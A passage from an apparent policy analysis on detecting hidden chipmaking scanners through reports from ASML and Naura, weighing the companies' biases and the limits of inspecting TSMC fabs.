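| Reports | Number of sites | Chance of a hidden scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuse | 21 | 75% |
| Only ASML accuses | 329 | 19% |
| Only Naura accuses | 17 | 24% |
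| Neither accuses | 633 | 3% |

When the two agree, their reports are useful. An accusation from ASML alone would be weak evidence, but if Naura made the same accusation, against the interests of its own government, a violation would be likely. But they would often disagree. Of the 100 hidden scanners, 64 would be at sites that only ASML had accused, and inspectors would have to visit all 329 of those sites to find them.

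ASML's and Naura's biases might be less opposed than they look, because both companies sell to Chinese fabs and could lose orders by reporting a customer. If they worried more about lost orders than about politics, they would tend to stay silent about the same violations. Naura would also gain if ASML were thrown out of China, so it might dispute ASML's reports even when those reports were accurate.

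Pairing would be even harder in the West. In August 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that TSMC was removing Chinese equipment from its newest production lines, partly because it was concerned about American restrictions. A Chinese toolmaker would have no machines there to service and no logs to read. China could put some of the toolmaker's engineers on its official inspection teams instead, but TSMC would be showing its fab to employees of a company that wants to replace TSMC's suppliers.
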